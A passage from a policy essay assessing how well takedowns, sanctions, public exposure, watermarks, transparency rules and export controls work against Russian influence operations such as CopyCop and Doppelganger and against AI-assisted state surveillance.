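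CopyCop also prepares for its sites to be taken down. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* describes mirrored copies that appear elsewhere when a site goes offline, often within the same range of internet addresses. A hosting company that finds one site can therefore check neighbouring addresses and remove the whole group. Recorded Future recommends that governments watch new domain registrations to find such groups before they attract readers. This seems sensible, but Recorded Future sells this kind of monitoring and gives no figures for how well it works.

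Doppelganger, a Russian operation, copied the websites of major European newspapers. Researchers exposed it in September 2022, and Meta removed its accounts that month. The EU sanctioned companies and people behind it in July 2023, and the United States did so in March 2024. The operation was still running in September 2024, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains.

Takedowns may still have limited the growth of Doppelganger and CopyCop, but nobody knows how large either would have become without them. A takedown mostly destroys an operation's audience, because a new site has no regular readers or search ranking and a new account has no followers. Removal should therefore do the most damage to an account that has spent months building trust, and the least to one of CopyCop's idle sites. To measure this effect properly, researchers would need to compare how many real people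 an operation reached before and after a removal, and record how long it took to recover.

Public exposure has a similar problem. CopyCop grew enormously in the year after Recorded Future exposed it. But exposure gave hosting companies a reason to remove sites and helped journalists recognize which supposed newspapers to distrust. It may also deter people with something to lose, such as a French advertising agency or a local influencer, though an American living in Moscow under Russian protection can joke about the publicity.

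Sanctions are similarly uneven. They can cut an operator off from Western banks and hosting companies and make it risky for contractors to help, but an operation based in Russia can continue without that support.

### Surveillance, where nothing is published

Watermarks and detectors are almost useless against surveillance. A police analyst who asks a model to summarise an activist's posts files the summary rather than publishing it, and the activist never sees it. Only the police could check it for a watermark, even a perfect one, and they already know they used a model.

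Transparency duties have the same gap. Article 50 has exceptions for AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. Companies and public bodies that use software to read people's emotions or sort them by biometric features must normally tell those people, but the European Commission confirms that this duty also has an exception for criminal investigations.

Measures against accounts can help earlier, when an agency or its contractor is still collecting data. In December 2021, Meta banned seven surveillance companies that had used its platforms to watch or deceive people, and sent warnings to about 50,000 likely targets. A platform that noticed accounts gathering posts for a tool like Qianyue could respond in the same way, whichever model analysed the posts afterwards. The limits on bulk downloading that Lermen and colleagues suggest would also work at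 this stage. These measures don't help people whose government can order a platform to hand over their data.

Trade restrictions on companies that sell surveillance equipment have not stopped the sales. In October 2019, the United States put Hikvision and iFlyTek on its export blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, restricting the companies' access to American technology. Seven years later, Chinese authorities are still buying Hikvision's cameras. Hardware restrictions could make the largest models more expensive to run, but a small open model that sorts posts needs only a few older chips.

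Public exposure may have more effect in countries where courts, legislators or voters can respond. In a democracy, a procurement notice like those researchers found in China could lead to a lawsuit or a cancelled contract.
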